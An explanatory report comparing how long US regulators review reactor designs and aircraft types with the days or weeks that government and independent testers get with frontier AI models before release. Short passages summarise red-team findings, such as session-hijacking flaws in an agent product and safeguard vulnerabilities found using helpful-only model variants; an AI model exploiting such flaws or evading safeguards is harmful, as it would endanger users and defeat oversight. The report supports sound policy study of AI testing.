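# Review time before release: frontier AI models compared with nuclear reactors and aircraft

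## What it means to review a product before release

In a pre-release review, people who did not make a product examine it before the public can use it or face its risks. In the United States, federal agencies review new reactor designs and new airliners, and the process has usually taken years. In recent years, companies that build frontier AI models (general-purpose models at or near the most capable of their time) have let government and independent testers examine some models before launch, usually for days or weeks. This difference in time is hard to interpret because the reviewers are not all doing the same job.

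### Reactor designs

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses commercial reactors in the United States. It can also approve a standard design, independent of any site or plan to build, through a design certification. The NRC's *Design Certification Applications for New Reactors* has eight entries (one is an amendment to an earlier certification), including Westinghouse's AP1000 and NuScale's small modular reactor. A 2025 rule change extended the term of a certification from 15 years to 40.

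The applicant must show that its reactor design is safe. *Standard Design Certifications*, in the government's online regulations (eCFR), requires an application to contain enough design information for the Commission to reach "a final conclusion on all safety questions" before it certifies the design. The core document is a final safety analysis report, which describes the plant, states its operating limits, and analyses how it behaves in normal operation and in accidents. The applicant must also describe a probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates the likelihood and consequences of various chains of failure, and propose the inspections and tests that a builder will later use to prove that the finished plant matches the design.

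In one required analysis, the applicant assumes that radioactive material has escaped from the core into the containment building with the reactor at full power. It then calculates the radiation dose to a person who stands at the edge of the plant's exclusion area for any two hours after the release begins, based on the containment's leak rate, any clean-up systems and the weather assumed for the site. The dose may not exceed 25 rem, about forty times what an average American receives in a year from all sources.

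NRC staff review the application. The Commission must also refer it to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent expert panel established under the Atomic Energy Act. The panel reports on the parts that concern safety. In November 2026 the NRC announced a rule narrowing the panel's reviews to safety-significant issues, including those raised by "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026). A certification is legally a rule, so the NRC must also publish a proposed version and take public comments.

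To certify the design, the Commission must determine, among other things, that there is "reasonable assurance" that the design conforms to the Atomic Energy Act and the NRC's regulations. It must also find that certification will not harm public health and safety. The general legal standard behind these findings, as quoted in the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024), is "reasonable assurance of adequate protection – not the elimination of all risk". According to the American Nuclear Society, a professional association, neither the Act, the NRC nor the courts have concretely defined adequate protection, and the NRC decides case by case. In practice, the agency presumes that a design protects the public adequately if it meets the applicable requirements, some of which, such as the 25-rem limit, are fairly exact.

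US law requires a company to have a licence to run a commercial reactor, but not a design certification. The company can instead submit its design as part of a licence application, or cite a design whose certification is still pending, at its own risk. Under the older two-step route, the company first obtains a construction permit, which lets it build a particular plant, and then an operating licence. The NRC may grant the permit with some safety questions still open if it has reasonable assurance that the applicant will resolve them before construction ends. A construction permit and a design certification are therefore different approvals based on different findings, which matters when comparing a recent reactor review with an older one.

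These rules are changing quickly. In March the NRC (2026) issued Part 53, an optional new licensing route, and on 1 July the NRC (2026) proposed revisions to the existing rules for almost every stage of a plant's life. A further rule, from October, lets applicants rely on earlier authorisations by the Department of Energy or the Department of War for reactors that those departments have already tested. This may leave the NRC with less to examine, but applicants must still show how the earlier authorisation satisfies the NRC's own regulations and account for anything that has changed since.

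### Aircraft types

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues a type certificate to approve "the design of the aircraft and all component parts" (FAA, *How it Works*, 2026).

Much of the early work is deciding which rules apply. Under the procedural regulations in the eCFR, an applicant must normally meet the airworthiness requirements in force on the day it applied. If a design has a novel or unusual feature that those requirements do not adequately cover, the FAA writes special conditions meant to provide a level of safety equivalent to that of the existing rules. The FAA calls the resulting set of rules the certification basis. The applicant then drafts certification plans describing how it will show compliance with each regulation, whether by test, analysis, inspection or simulation. The FAA judges whether those methods are technically sound.

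By the end of the review, the applicant must have shown compliance with every applicable requirement, told the FAA how it did so, and provided a statement certifying that it has complied. The FAA may carry out any inspection, flight test or ground test it needs to check this. To ensure that the FAA tests the aircraft described in the drawings, the applicant may not alter it between showing that it conforms to the design and handing it over for an FAA test, unless the agency agrees otherwise.

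The U.S. Code's *Type certificates, production certificates, airworthiness certificates, and design and production organization certificates* (2019) requires the head of the FAA to issue a type certificate on finding that the aircraft is properly designed and manufactured, performs properly, and meets the regulations and minimum standards. FAA regulations also require a finding that no feature or characteristic makes the aircraft unsafe for its category, so a design can satisfy each specific rule and still fail. The FAA can also approve a design that misses a specific airworthiness rule if compensating factors provide an equivalent level of safety. An applicant who meets these requirements is entitled to the certificate, whereas the NRC "may" issue a design certification once it has made its findings.

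The other aviation approvals depend on the type certificate. A manufacturer needs a production certificate to produce duplicates of an approved design, and the FAA grants a standard airworthiness certificate to an individual aircraft only if it conforms to its type certificate. Prototypes can fly under experimental permissions, but an airline cannot put an uncertificated type into passenger service.

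### Frontier AI models

No agency in the United States or Britain certifies frontier models. Some organizations outside the developer do pre-deployment testing, which means they get access to a model and test it before its public release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, does this for the US government. The AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, does it for the British government. Independent evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research do similar work under arrangements with individual developers.

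CAISI gets access to models by agreement with developers. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported that its 2024 partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing on renegotiated terms. The agreements cover evaluations before release, assessments afterwards and related research. Testers typically want to know how much a model would help someone do harm, such as breaking into a computer network, and how easily a user can get around its safeguards.

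In June 2026 President Trump ordered several agencies to design another voluntary framework (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). It would let developers give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners", who also get early access. The Next Web reported that an earlier draft had proposed 90 days of mandatory testing. The signed order states that it does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

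The order provides for a threshold above which the government would like to see a model early, but meeting it does not oblige the developer to hold the model back. Agencies are to build a classified process for benchmarking the cyber capabilities of AI models, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then determines which models count as "covered frontier models".

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objected that the order does not publicly define the term and that the NSA's director both sets the standard and applies it, with no outside party to catch mistakes. Liu proposed that federally funded research centres act as independent assessors. Liu conceded that this would take more time and resources, but said the centres already have the contracts, secure facilities and technical staff that the work requires.

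A tester can measure what fraction of a set of hacking tasks a model completes, but no published US or British government standard sets the fraction at which release becomes unacceptable. AI testing has no equivalent of the 25-rem limit, or even of the looser "adequate protection" standard above it. Leading developers have written thresholds into their own safety policies, and they generally judge for themselves whether a model has crossed one. If outside testers find something alarming, they can tell the developer, but under the voluntary testing framework the developer decides what to do about it. The June order does, however, leave intact whatever powers agencies hold over developers under other laws.

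### Who has to prove what

The main difference is that reactors and aircraft legally require approval, with the burden of proof on the applicant, while AI testing is mostly measurement done at the developer's invitation. In NRC hearings, *Burden of proof* places that burden on the applicant, or on whoever proposes an order, unless the presiding officer decides otherwise. This regulation does not govern the rulemaking that certifies a reactor design, but the practical effect is much the same because the Commission cannot certify a design until it has a basis for its findings. An aircraft applicant likewise "must" show compliance.

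The burden of proof matters for review time because it determines what happens when reviewers are still unsure. If the NRC or the FAA has an open question on a required finding, the product stays unapproved. The applicant bears the delay, so it has a strong reason to supply the missing analysis. AI developers can release a model while testers still have open questions, leaving any remaining tests undone at launch. Required approval does not guarantee a good review, since careless reviewers can approve a bad design. Voluntary testing can also turn up a serious flaw that the developer then fixes.

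In safety engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. The organisation that wants to build or run the system makes this argument when it applies for approval, and reviewers look for flaws in it.

In a reactor design certification, the final safety analysis report comes closest to a safety case. An aircraft applicant's test reports and computations serve a similar purpose. Outsiders who test an AI model may have no such document, so they can be producing evidence for an argument that nobody has yet written down. That makes it hard to say when they have tested enough.

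### Duration, effort and depth

Discussions of "review time" conflate three quantities. Calendar duration is the time between the application, or the testers' first access, and the decision or release. Reviewer effort is the number of person-hours reviewers spend. Depth of review is how much of what matters to safety the reviewers examine, and how independently of the developer they do it.

A longer review can involve less work than a shorter one. If ten testers work 40-hour weeks on a model for three weeks, they put in 1,200 hours. An engineer who spends half of every working week on a reactor application for a year puts in about 1,000, although that review lasts about seventeen times as long. A review's duration can also include time when nobody is reviewing anything, such as while an applicant prepares its answer to a formal question from the NRC.

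The depth of a review is harder to measure, and hours are a poor guide to it. Under the U.S. Code, the FAA may rely on certifications of compliance from design organisations that it has examined and certified. This saves the agency time, and whether it makes the review shallower depends on how much one trusts a manufacturer's engineers to judge their own employer's product. NRC staff may also spend fewer hours on reactors that use its new route for those already authorised by another department, but partly because that department has already done some of the work. For AI models, depth depends a good deal on access. A team that can only type questions to the finished product will learn less in a hundred hours than a team that can also switch off the model's safeguards and see the developer's own test results.

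The reactor's three-year review was about fifty times as long as the model's three-week one, but that ratio is a very poor measure of how much more anyone learned about the reactor. The comparison is still relevant to policy. Developers now release new frontier models within months of one another, and it is an open question whether that pace rules out a thorough regulatory review or whether the short testing windows come from things that governments and developers could change, such as when testers get access, how many testers there are, and whether anyone has to wait for their answer.

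## How long testers have had with frontier AI models

A developer may state how long testers had with a model in its system card, the technical and safety report published with a new model, and an evaluator may state how long it had in a separate report. For many models, neither does. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects the public figures for models from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026. miclchen used an AI model for the research, then spot-checked and corrected the results. From September 2024 onwards, the stated periods range from three working days to three weeks. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes a wider range, from no access before release to more than 20 business days, but also reports that outside evaluators continue to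 get "days rather than weeks".

Strictly, a testing window runs from the testers' first access to the model's release, but few published figures measure exactly that. Some give the length of access, and others give the time evaluators spent working. Working time can be shorter because the developer needs time to act on the results. For example, a tester who receives a model a week before launch may have to send results after five days. Testers also often work on a checkpoint, a version saved partway through development, which may differ from the released model.

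### Early tests

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to probe GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before launch. OpenAI did not state how long any of the experts had the model, so the recruiting date doesn't show that they had more time than testers of later models. METR, then called ARC Evals, tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 before deployment in the first half of 2023. According to *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a 2024 post on the blog AI Lab Watch, METR seems to have had no special access to any model between that testing and the time the post was written.

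Christina Knight was a policy adviser at CAISI when it was still the US AI Safety Institute. In Frazier, Knight and Patja's *Christina Knight on AI Safety Institutes and Testing Frontier AI Models* (2025), she said that the institute's early mandate focused on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, hacking, and models that could help develop other models in harmful ways.

The US and UK AI Safety Institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it in October 2024. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describe their time as "a limited period of access" and give no number of days in their account of the method. Staff first ran trial tests on a small development set of tasks and read the results by hand to find faults that might have made the model seem weaker than it was. They then adjusted the prompts and test environments, ran the full set, and gave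 Anthropic their initial findings before release. They expected real users to find ways to improve the model's performance and get round its safeguards more thoroughly than the testers had. They wrote that a longer test with more resources and more kinds of agent software could support more robust conclusions.

US AISI and UK AISI (2024) had more trouble testing OpenAI's o1, released that December. They received an early version that lacked some of the safeguards planned for the public release and had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. Staff adapted their software to help it recover from errors and ran the full set of tests. Some problems remained, so they made further fixes and ran everything again. On UK AISI's easier, "technical non-expert" hacking tasks, o1 solved 79% within ten attempts, compared with 90% for the best older model. The institutes noted that a version better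 optimised for tool use might score higher on many of the tests, so it is unclear whether o1 was worse at these tasks or merely unfinished. The testers also spent part of their limited time dealing with faults in a version that differed from the released one.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shortened its safety testing. OpenAI released o3 the same month, and TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quoted METR as saying that it evaluated the model in "a relatively short time" and used only simple agent scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and take many steps. METR expected higher scores with more elicitation, the work of getting a model to show the most it can do. OpenAI's system card says the test lasted 15 days, while METR's report says three weeks. Three weeks contain 15 working days, so both may describe the same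 period.

For some tests, the public knows what access testers had but not how long they had it. According to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, CAISI found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks online. In certain conditions, an attacker could take control of a user's session and impersonate the user. CAISI's trial attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day. AISI tested the safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 using "helpful-only" variants, which do not refuse harmful requests, and could read the safety monitor's reasoning. It found more than a dozen vulnerabilities. Without knowing the number of days or staff, outsiders cannot judge how much work this took.

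### Testing windows from 2024 to April 2026

"Unknown" in the table means that the named sources don't include the length of the tester's access. A dash means that they contain no information on the point.

| Model and release | Tester | Length of access or testing | What the tester could use | What the tester said the time prevented | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (February 2024) | Outside groups | "A number of weeks" | Questions and answers only, through an API | — | miclchen |
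| GPT-4o (May 2024) | Outside red-teamers | Unknown for each tester; the programme ran from early March to late June | Snapshots from different stages of training | — | miclchen |
| o1-mini and o1-preview (September 2024) | METR | 12 days and 6 days, to the end of testing | — | — | miclchen |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded (October 2024) | US and UK institutes | Unknown | A pre-release version | More robust conclusions; more agent designs | US AISI and UK AISI |
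| o1 (December 2024) | US and UK institutes | Unknown | An early version without the full safeguards | Clearer conclusions; more agent designs | US AISI and UK AISI |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | METR | Most of the work in one week | — | — | miclchen |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days | An earlier checkpoint | — | miclchen |
| o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | METR | 15 days or three weeks | — | More elicitation | miclchen; TechCrunch |
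| ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 (2025) | AISI | Unknown | Helpful-only variants; the safety monitor's reasoning | — | Burges Salmon |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | Three weeks of testing | Checkpoints, the first on 10 July | — | miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | AISI and Apollo Research | Less than a week | An early snapshot (AISI) | — | Charnock and colleagues; miclchen |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | Two weeks | Checkpoints, the first on 4 November | — | miclchen |
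| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | AISI | 8 days | — | — | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | CAISI | One week, with at least 2–3 days of red-teaming | — | — | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | AISI | 3 working days | — | — | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | CAISI | One week | — | — | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Apollo Research | Unknown | Two checkpoints | Developing the experiments needed for a formal assessment | miclchen |
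| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days | Two checkpoints, for biology tests | — | miclchen |

These figures do not show a steady decline. METR's time with OpenAI's models grew from six days for o1-preview to three weeks for GPT-5. METR found its time with o3 short even though it had much less with o1-preview, perhaps because a more capable model can take longer to test well. AISI's time with Anthropic's models was under a week for Sonnet 4.5, eight days for Opus 4.5 and three working days for Opus 4.6. These are too few cases to call a trend, and miclchen warns that undisclosed testing periods may be quite different from the published ones.

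Apollo's test of Opus 4.6 is the clearest case of a short testing window limiting what a tester could conclude. Apollo received one checkpoint on 24 January and another on 26 January. It expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment. Anthropic released the model on 5 February, 12 days after the first checkpoint, but Apollo has indicated that its testing window was shorter than that. Anthropic described the earlier arrangement for outside tests of Sonnet 4.5 as "fairly short notice".

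The European Union's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, as quoted by miclchen, treats at least 20 business days, or four weeks, as appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. AEF-1, a 2025 standard on minimum conditions for outside evaluations, describes the same period as often necessary for substantially novel systems. No test in the table with a stated number of days or weeks reaches 20 business days. The GPT-5 test may come close, because METR received its first checkpoint four weeks before release, but it is unclear whether METR kept access until launch day. AISI had three working days with Opus 4.6, less than a sixth of the European figure.

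Charnock and colleagues explain that the extra time lets evaluators design tests for the particular model, fix faults in those tests and run them again. Evaluators are then less likely to miss or overestimate a dangerous capability. Some kinds of test need far more time than others. Longer testing also requires more support from the developer's staff and may delay the launch.

Here too, duration is a poor measure of effort. Microsoft's AI Red Team spent several weeks testing versions of GPT-5 with more than 70 experts, which could easily be more labour than a small evaluator manages in a longer period. But Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI, so its work does not count as independent testing.

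### Testers' complaints in July 2026

Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, published in July 2026, reported that some testers were getting far less time with models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Its sources did not tie their accounts to particular models, so the accounts cannot fill the gaps in the table, but they suggest that conditions had worsened for at least some testers since the longer METR evaluations of 2025.

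Testers also told Axios that they often share a single access point with other testers and that its usage is capped, which limits how much testing they can do in the time available. When US AISI and UK AISI tested o1, the US institute gave it ten attempts at each of 40 hacking challenges, with up to 100 messages per attempt. One benchmark could therefore take as many as 40,000 messages, and the institutes ran their tests twice because of the faults in the early version. As a hypothetical example, if four teams equally shared 10,000 messages a day, each would need up to 16 days for one such run and could finish only half of it in an eight-day window.

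Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, blamed the short windows, limited access and expensive benchmarks on the fact that testing is voluntary, so testers have to stay on a company's "good side" to keep their access. This seems right about the windows, since testers who need to be invited back can't easily demand more time. It is less convincing about cost, because a legal right to test a model would not lower the price of the information some benchmarks require. EquiStamp, a company that evaluates models, told Axios that a client wanted a hacking benchmark built on serious, unpublished software flaws. To build it responsibly, EquiStamp said, it would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, competing with the Russian and North Korean governments.

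### Access for the US government

The number of days of access CAISI gets under its current agreements with developers is unknown. It can continue unfinished work by assessing models after release, but by then the public already has them. According to Axios, CAISI renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit the Commerce secretary's directives and President Trump's AI action plan. The one-week windows for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 predate CAISI's announcement of these changes in May 2026, so they are weak evidence of how much time it gets now.

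By November 2026 the body had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about its independence.

The executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June provides for up to 30 days of government access before a model goes to "trusted partners". The public release can come later still, though people sometimes shorten this to 30 days before release. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that offered the government three days would still be within the order's terms. The Federation of American Scientists pointed out that the order sets no public criteria for choosing the partners.

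Thirty calendar days contain 20 to 22 weekdays, so the longest period requested in the American order is about the same as the shortest described as appropriate for most evaluations in the European code. The order's tests are also narrower, because they concern what a model can do in cyberattacks, while the European figure applies to systemic risks generally.

The administration finished the detailed framework for these tests by its August deadline. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, described it as a voluntary set of assessments of models' offensive hacking abilities. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final and said companies would meet the administration the next day to discuss it, but gave no details (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). CBS News reported that the White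 House had still not published the framework on 10 September, and The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about it. So it is unknown whether the framework guarantees agencies a minimum period, or how much of the 30 days they have used for any model.

### Who tests first

Until September 2026, AISI had usually tested Anthropic's new models before release, but it did not get Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated 1 September, describes Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1 as the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5.1 is available for general use, while Mythos 5.1, which has looser restrictions on biology and hacking, is available only to vetted users. METR tested the model, and the card reports that METR's findings agreed with Anthropic's assessment of how far the model could speed up AI research.

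Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, called this the first time AISI had been left out of pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, cites the Financial Times' sources as saying the decision caused concern within the British government and AISI. AISI could presumably use Fable 5.1 after release like any other customer, but that is a poor substitute. Charnock and colleagues warn that a commercial version's safeguards can hide the full extent of a model's abilities, and that usage limits can prevent testers from running enough trials for reliable statistics.

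Later that month Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior US official said that the aim was to secure American systems before the models went to allies, and that this had been the policy for "every new frontier model". This was formally a request, but Anthropic had good reason to take it seriously because the government had blocked it earlier in 2026 from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. Anthropic said that it was working with the government to widen access to Mythos 5.1.

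*White House tells AI giants to hold models back* (Koopman, 2026) reported that AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. That fits the official's account if US agencies had finished with Astra before AISI began, but the order of testing and the length of AISI's access are unknown. The request reportedly also covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which all launched on 22 September. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that neither company answered when asked to confirm this.

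The order matters because tests run one after the other take longer than tests run at the same time. For Opus 4.6, CAISI had one week and AISI had three working days, which can fit into the same week if both test at once. If AISI must wait for CAISI to finish, the developer has to hold the model for longer, or AISI gets no time before launch. AISI had no time with Mythos 5.1 before its release.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had withdrawn the request, so developers could again give AISI early access without defying Washington. The Straits Times carried the news in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), with no immediate comment from the companies or President Trump's representatives. The reversal does not require developers to give early access, and each developer still decides when and for how long AISI may test its models.

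## How the years of a reactor design review are spent

Outsiders know little about how AI testers spend their time with a model. The NRC has documented its reactor reviews in far more detail, partly because its commissioners asked the staff in 2014 whether design certifications could go faster and whether the agency's time estimates were realistic. The staff replied in *10 CFR Part 52 Application Reviews*. The latest version, from March 2016, covers nine applications, the earliest from the late 1980s.

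### From application to certification

The NRC begins with an acceptance review of about two months, in which the staff decide whether an application contains enough information. They used to accept any application with enough information to "begin" a review. After several of those reviews ran into trouble, they required enough to "conduct" one. In December 2013, they applied this stricter test and turned away the first application for the APR1400, a large reactor from Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power. The company applied again a year later, and the NRC accepted the new application in March 2015. The official duration of the APR1400 review does not include the first attempt.

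An accepted application goes through a safety review in six phases:

1. The staff write a preliminary safety evaluation and send the applicant formal questions, called requests for additional information.
2. They write a fuller evaluation that lists the unresolved points as "open items".
3. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards reviews that evaluation.
4. The staff resolve the open items with the applicant and write an advance version with none left.
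5. The committee reviews the advance version.
6. The staff issue the final safety evaluation.

The staff's technical work is heaviest in phases 1 and 2. In November 2026, the NRC announced a rule that narrows the committee's role and affects phases 3 and 5. The rule takes effect 75 days after publication unless the agency receives significant adverse comments (Newsroom America).

The last stage is the rulemaking that certifies the design. The agency used to allow about 12 months for the proposed rule and another 12 for the final one, but in 2009 it cut the planned total to 12.5 months. It also planned to start the rulemaking at the end of phase 4, once the staff had resolved all the safety issues, so that the rulemaking could run alongside the last two phases.

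By 2016 the NRC staff's targets for a large light-water reactor (one cooled by ordinary water) were 2 months for acceptance, 42 for the safety review and about 8 more to finish the rule, or 52 months in all. The staff had lengthened the safety review target from 30 months to make it more realistic. They still treated 42 months as a goal they might miss if a design was unusual, needed a long test programme or raised an unsettled policy question.

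### One question from start to finish

Much of a review consists of questions and answers. A reviewer who finds a gap in an application should first draft the relevant part of the safety evaluation, to check that the missing information is needed for a safety finding. The staff adopted this order after the ESBWR review, when they sent General Electric many requests in a short period and both sides struggled to process them. Once the reviewer has written a request, managers check it for quality and clarity, and the applicant can ask for a call to find out what the reviewer wants and why.

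The NRC once assumed that applicants would answer its requests within 30 days. It later decided that 30 days was an unrealistic average and considered allowing 45 to 60 days for the most complex issues, since an answer may require a new test or computer model. Reviewers can work on another project while they wait. When the answer arrives, they may accept it, ask a follow-up question or audit the applicant's calculations. If the issue is unresolved at the end of phase 2, it becomes an open item, which the staff must close by the end of phase 4. The NRC can close a request while the underlying issue is unresolved, so the number of closed requests can overstate progress.

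The emergency cooling valves in NuScale's small modular reactor are a good example. The NRC's *Lessons Learned from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff's Review* (2022) describes the case as one continuing issue and does not list each request. The valve system included an inadvertent actuation block valve, which keeps the emergency valves from opening at the wrong time. NuScale had not described this part in its first meetings with the NRC. When it applied in December 2016, the tests and engineering evaluations that reviewers needed were not available.

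NuScale therefore tested the valve system during the review. The results led it to make many design changes, which required more analysis by the company and more checking by the staff. The review also raised a legal question about how the single-failure criterion applied to the block valve. Under this criterion, a designer must show that a safety system still works if any one component fails. The staff and NuScale took the question to the agency's senior leadership, which resolved it. The staff issued their final safety evaluation in August 2020.

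The valve system was among 29 "highly challenging issues" the staff tracked for NuScale. Another was whether the reactor could restart its own chain reaction after emergency cooling began, because of how boron, which absorbs neutrons, would spread through the water. NuScale had asked for 60 days to answer each request instead of the 30 the NRC proposed, and it met the longer limit about 70% of the time. Late answers kept the NRC from declaring phase 2 complete for key chapters on how the reactor behaves in accidents. The NRC still finished within its planned 42 months, but the design changes added many hours to the staff's work.

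### Durations and costs

The table combines the NRC staff's durations with costs from the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Recommendations for Enhancing the Safety Focus of New Reactor Regulatory Reviews* (2018). The institute (NEI), an industry body, took most of its figures from a letter that the NRC's chairman sent to a senator in 2015. Total time runs from the month of application to the month of certification, and it can be shorter than the sum of the three stages because the stages can overlap. A dash means these sources give no figure.

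| Design | Acceptance (months) | Safety review (months) | Rulemaking (months) | Total time (months) | Cost of review (millions of 2017 dollars) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ABWR | 36 | 61 | 34 | 98 | 32.1 |
| System 80+ | 26 | 39 | 33 | 98 | 24.1 |
| AP600 | 6 | 69 | 15 | 90 | 41.0 |
| AP1000 | 3 | 27 | 19 | 46 | 55.4, including the amendment |
| AP1000 amendment | 8 | 43 | 17 | 55 | Included above |
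| ESBWR | 4 | 63 | 43 | 109 | 78.4 |
| US EPR | 2 | Suspended in February 2015 | — | — | 90.6 |
| US-APWR | 2 | Slowed from November 2013; unfinished | — | — | 94.8 up to April 2015 |
| APR1400 | 2 | 42 (planned) | 13 (planned) | — | — |
| NuScale | — | 42 (planned and met) | — | — | 67–77 (2018 forecast) |

The ABWR's total starts in March 1989, when General Electric submitted the last part of its application. The wait was 116 months from September 1987, when the company submitted the first part. The APR1400 review was on schedule when the NRC staff last updated their report, a year after they accepted the application.

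The costs are the NRC's charges for its reviews, including work before the application, and exclude what the companies spent on their own engineers. NEI adjusted each cost for inflation from a single year, so the figures are approximate. NEI calculated that the cost of a design certification review had more than quadrupled since the late 1990s, and attributed much of the increase to unnecessary questions. Its members include reactor companies that pay these fees.

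NuScale had paid more than $28 million for the first 14 months of its review, or about $2 million a month. It expected the monthly bill to fall because NRC staff do most of their work in the first year and a half. The NRC had originally forecast that the review would cost $40 million. By 2018, NuScale expected it to cost $55 million to $65 million, plus $12 million for earlier discussions.

The costs don't track the durations. The ABWR review took more than nine years and cost $32 million, while the US EPR review had cost $91 million after about seven years without reaching a certification. NRC staff warned that the durations may not reflect their level of effort, because the totals include policy disputes, late answers and pauses that applicants requested. They proposed reporting review time separately from total duration in future. If an applicant asked for a one-year pause during a 42-month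 review, the NRC would report a 42-month safety review and a total duration of 54 months. The older figures don't separate the two, so the table alone doesn't show how much of the AP600's 69 months the staff spent reviewing it.

### What lengthened the reviews

The first design reviews took a long time partly because the NRC was still working out its process. With the ABWR and System 80+, the staff and the applicants had to settle how much detail a certification needed and what inspections a finished plant would have to pass. The staff needed fewer resources to review System 80+, the second of the two.

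Both the NRC and GE Hitachi, the reactor's designer, delayed the review of the ESBWR. In 2006 the NRC set up an office for new reactors, which changed some of the reviewers. In 2007 it revised its licensing rules and guidance, which changed what it expected from an application. GE Hitachi changed the design late in the review in response to prospective customers, so NRC staff had to examine parts of it again.

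In late 2011 the NRC asked for more information about the ESBWR's steam dryer, which removes droplets from the steam before it reaches the turbine. It asked because of experience at operating plants that had raised their power output. By the staff's dates, the safety review had ended early that year, so this technical problem arose during rulemaking. It helps explain why the ESBWR's rulemaking took 43 months, far longer than the legal work alone should take.

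#### The US EPR

The French company Areva applied in December 2007 for certification of an American version of its EPR, a large reactor already under construction in Finland and France. Areva considered the design an evolution of existing ones and did not expect to need new tests or research.

The hardest problem was the digital control system, the computers that monitor the plant and trigger its safety equipment. Reactors have several safety channels so that the plant stays safe if one fails. This works only if the channels are independent, so that a fault in one cannot disable another, and diverse, so that the same software flaw does not disable them all. In July 2013, after Areva had tried several times to fix the problem, the staff told the company that it had not adequately demonstrated either property. They also found the system unnecessarily complex, which was the main reason Areva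 could not demonstrate them.

In a joint working group, EPR regulators from Finland, France, China and other countries repeatedly raised the independence of the plant's systems as one of their main issues. That suggests the delay came largely from the design rather than from an overcautious American regulator.

Areva also kept revising its safety analysis report, including sections that the staff had already reviewed. A change in one section could affect others, so reviewers had to recheck their findings. Areva made some of the changes to keep the American design in line with the plants it was building abroad. The staff let Areva send draft answers for comment to reduce the number of rounds of questions, but ended the practice because it gave them more to read and did not resolve the issues any faster.

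In late 2013 Areva asked the NRC staff to concentrate on the chapters with few problems and promised to freeze the design in those chapters. Areva then ran into budget trouble, and after the staff had issued part of their evaluation, the company pointed out that some of the information in that part was out of date. By then the NRC had revised its schedule repeatedly. In February 2015 Areva asked the NRC to suspend the review.

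#### The US-APWR

Mitsubishi Heavy Industries also applied in December 2007, for a version of its Japanese APWR. The review began slowly because the NRC had not budgeted for it and already had a queue of other applications.

Mitsubishi then changed two of its methods, including the computer code it used to calculate how heat and water would move through the reactor. The staff had to review the modified code before they could review the accident analysis that relied on it, so adding reviewers to the accident analysis would not have removed the wait.

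Mitsubishi also changed how it calculated the effects of an earthquake. It first represented the ground under the plant as a set of springs, then switched to the finite element method, which divides a structure and its surroundings into many small pieces and calculates how each one moves. The seismic review led to changes in the plant's layout, and the company needed new methods to show that the main buildings would not slide.

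Mitsubishi supported its application with 163 technical reports but had submitted only 47 of them by the end of the review's first year. The staff therefore spent much of the review on material that did not exist when they planned the work.

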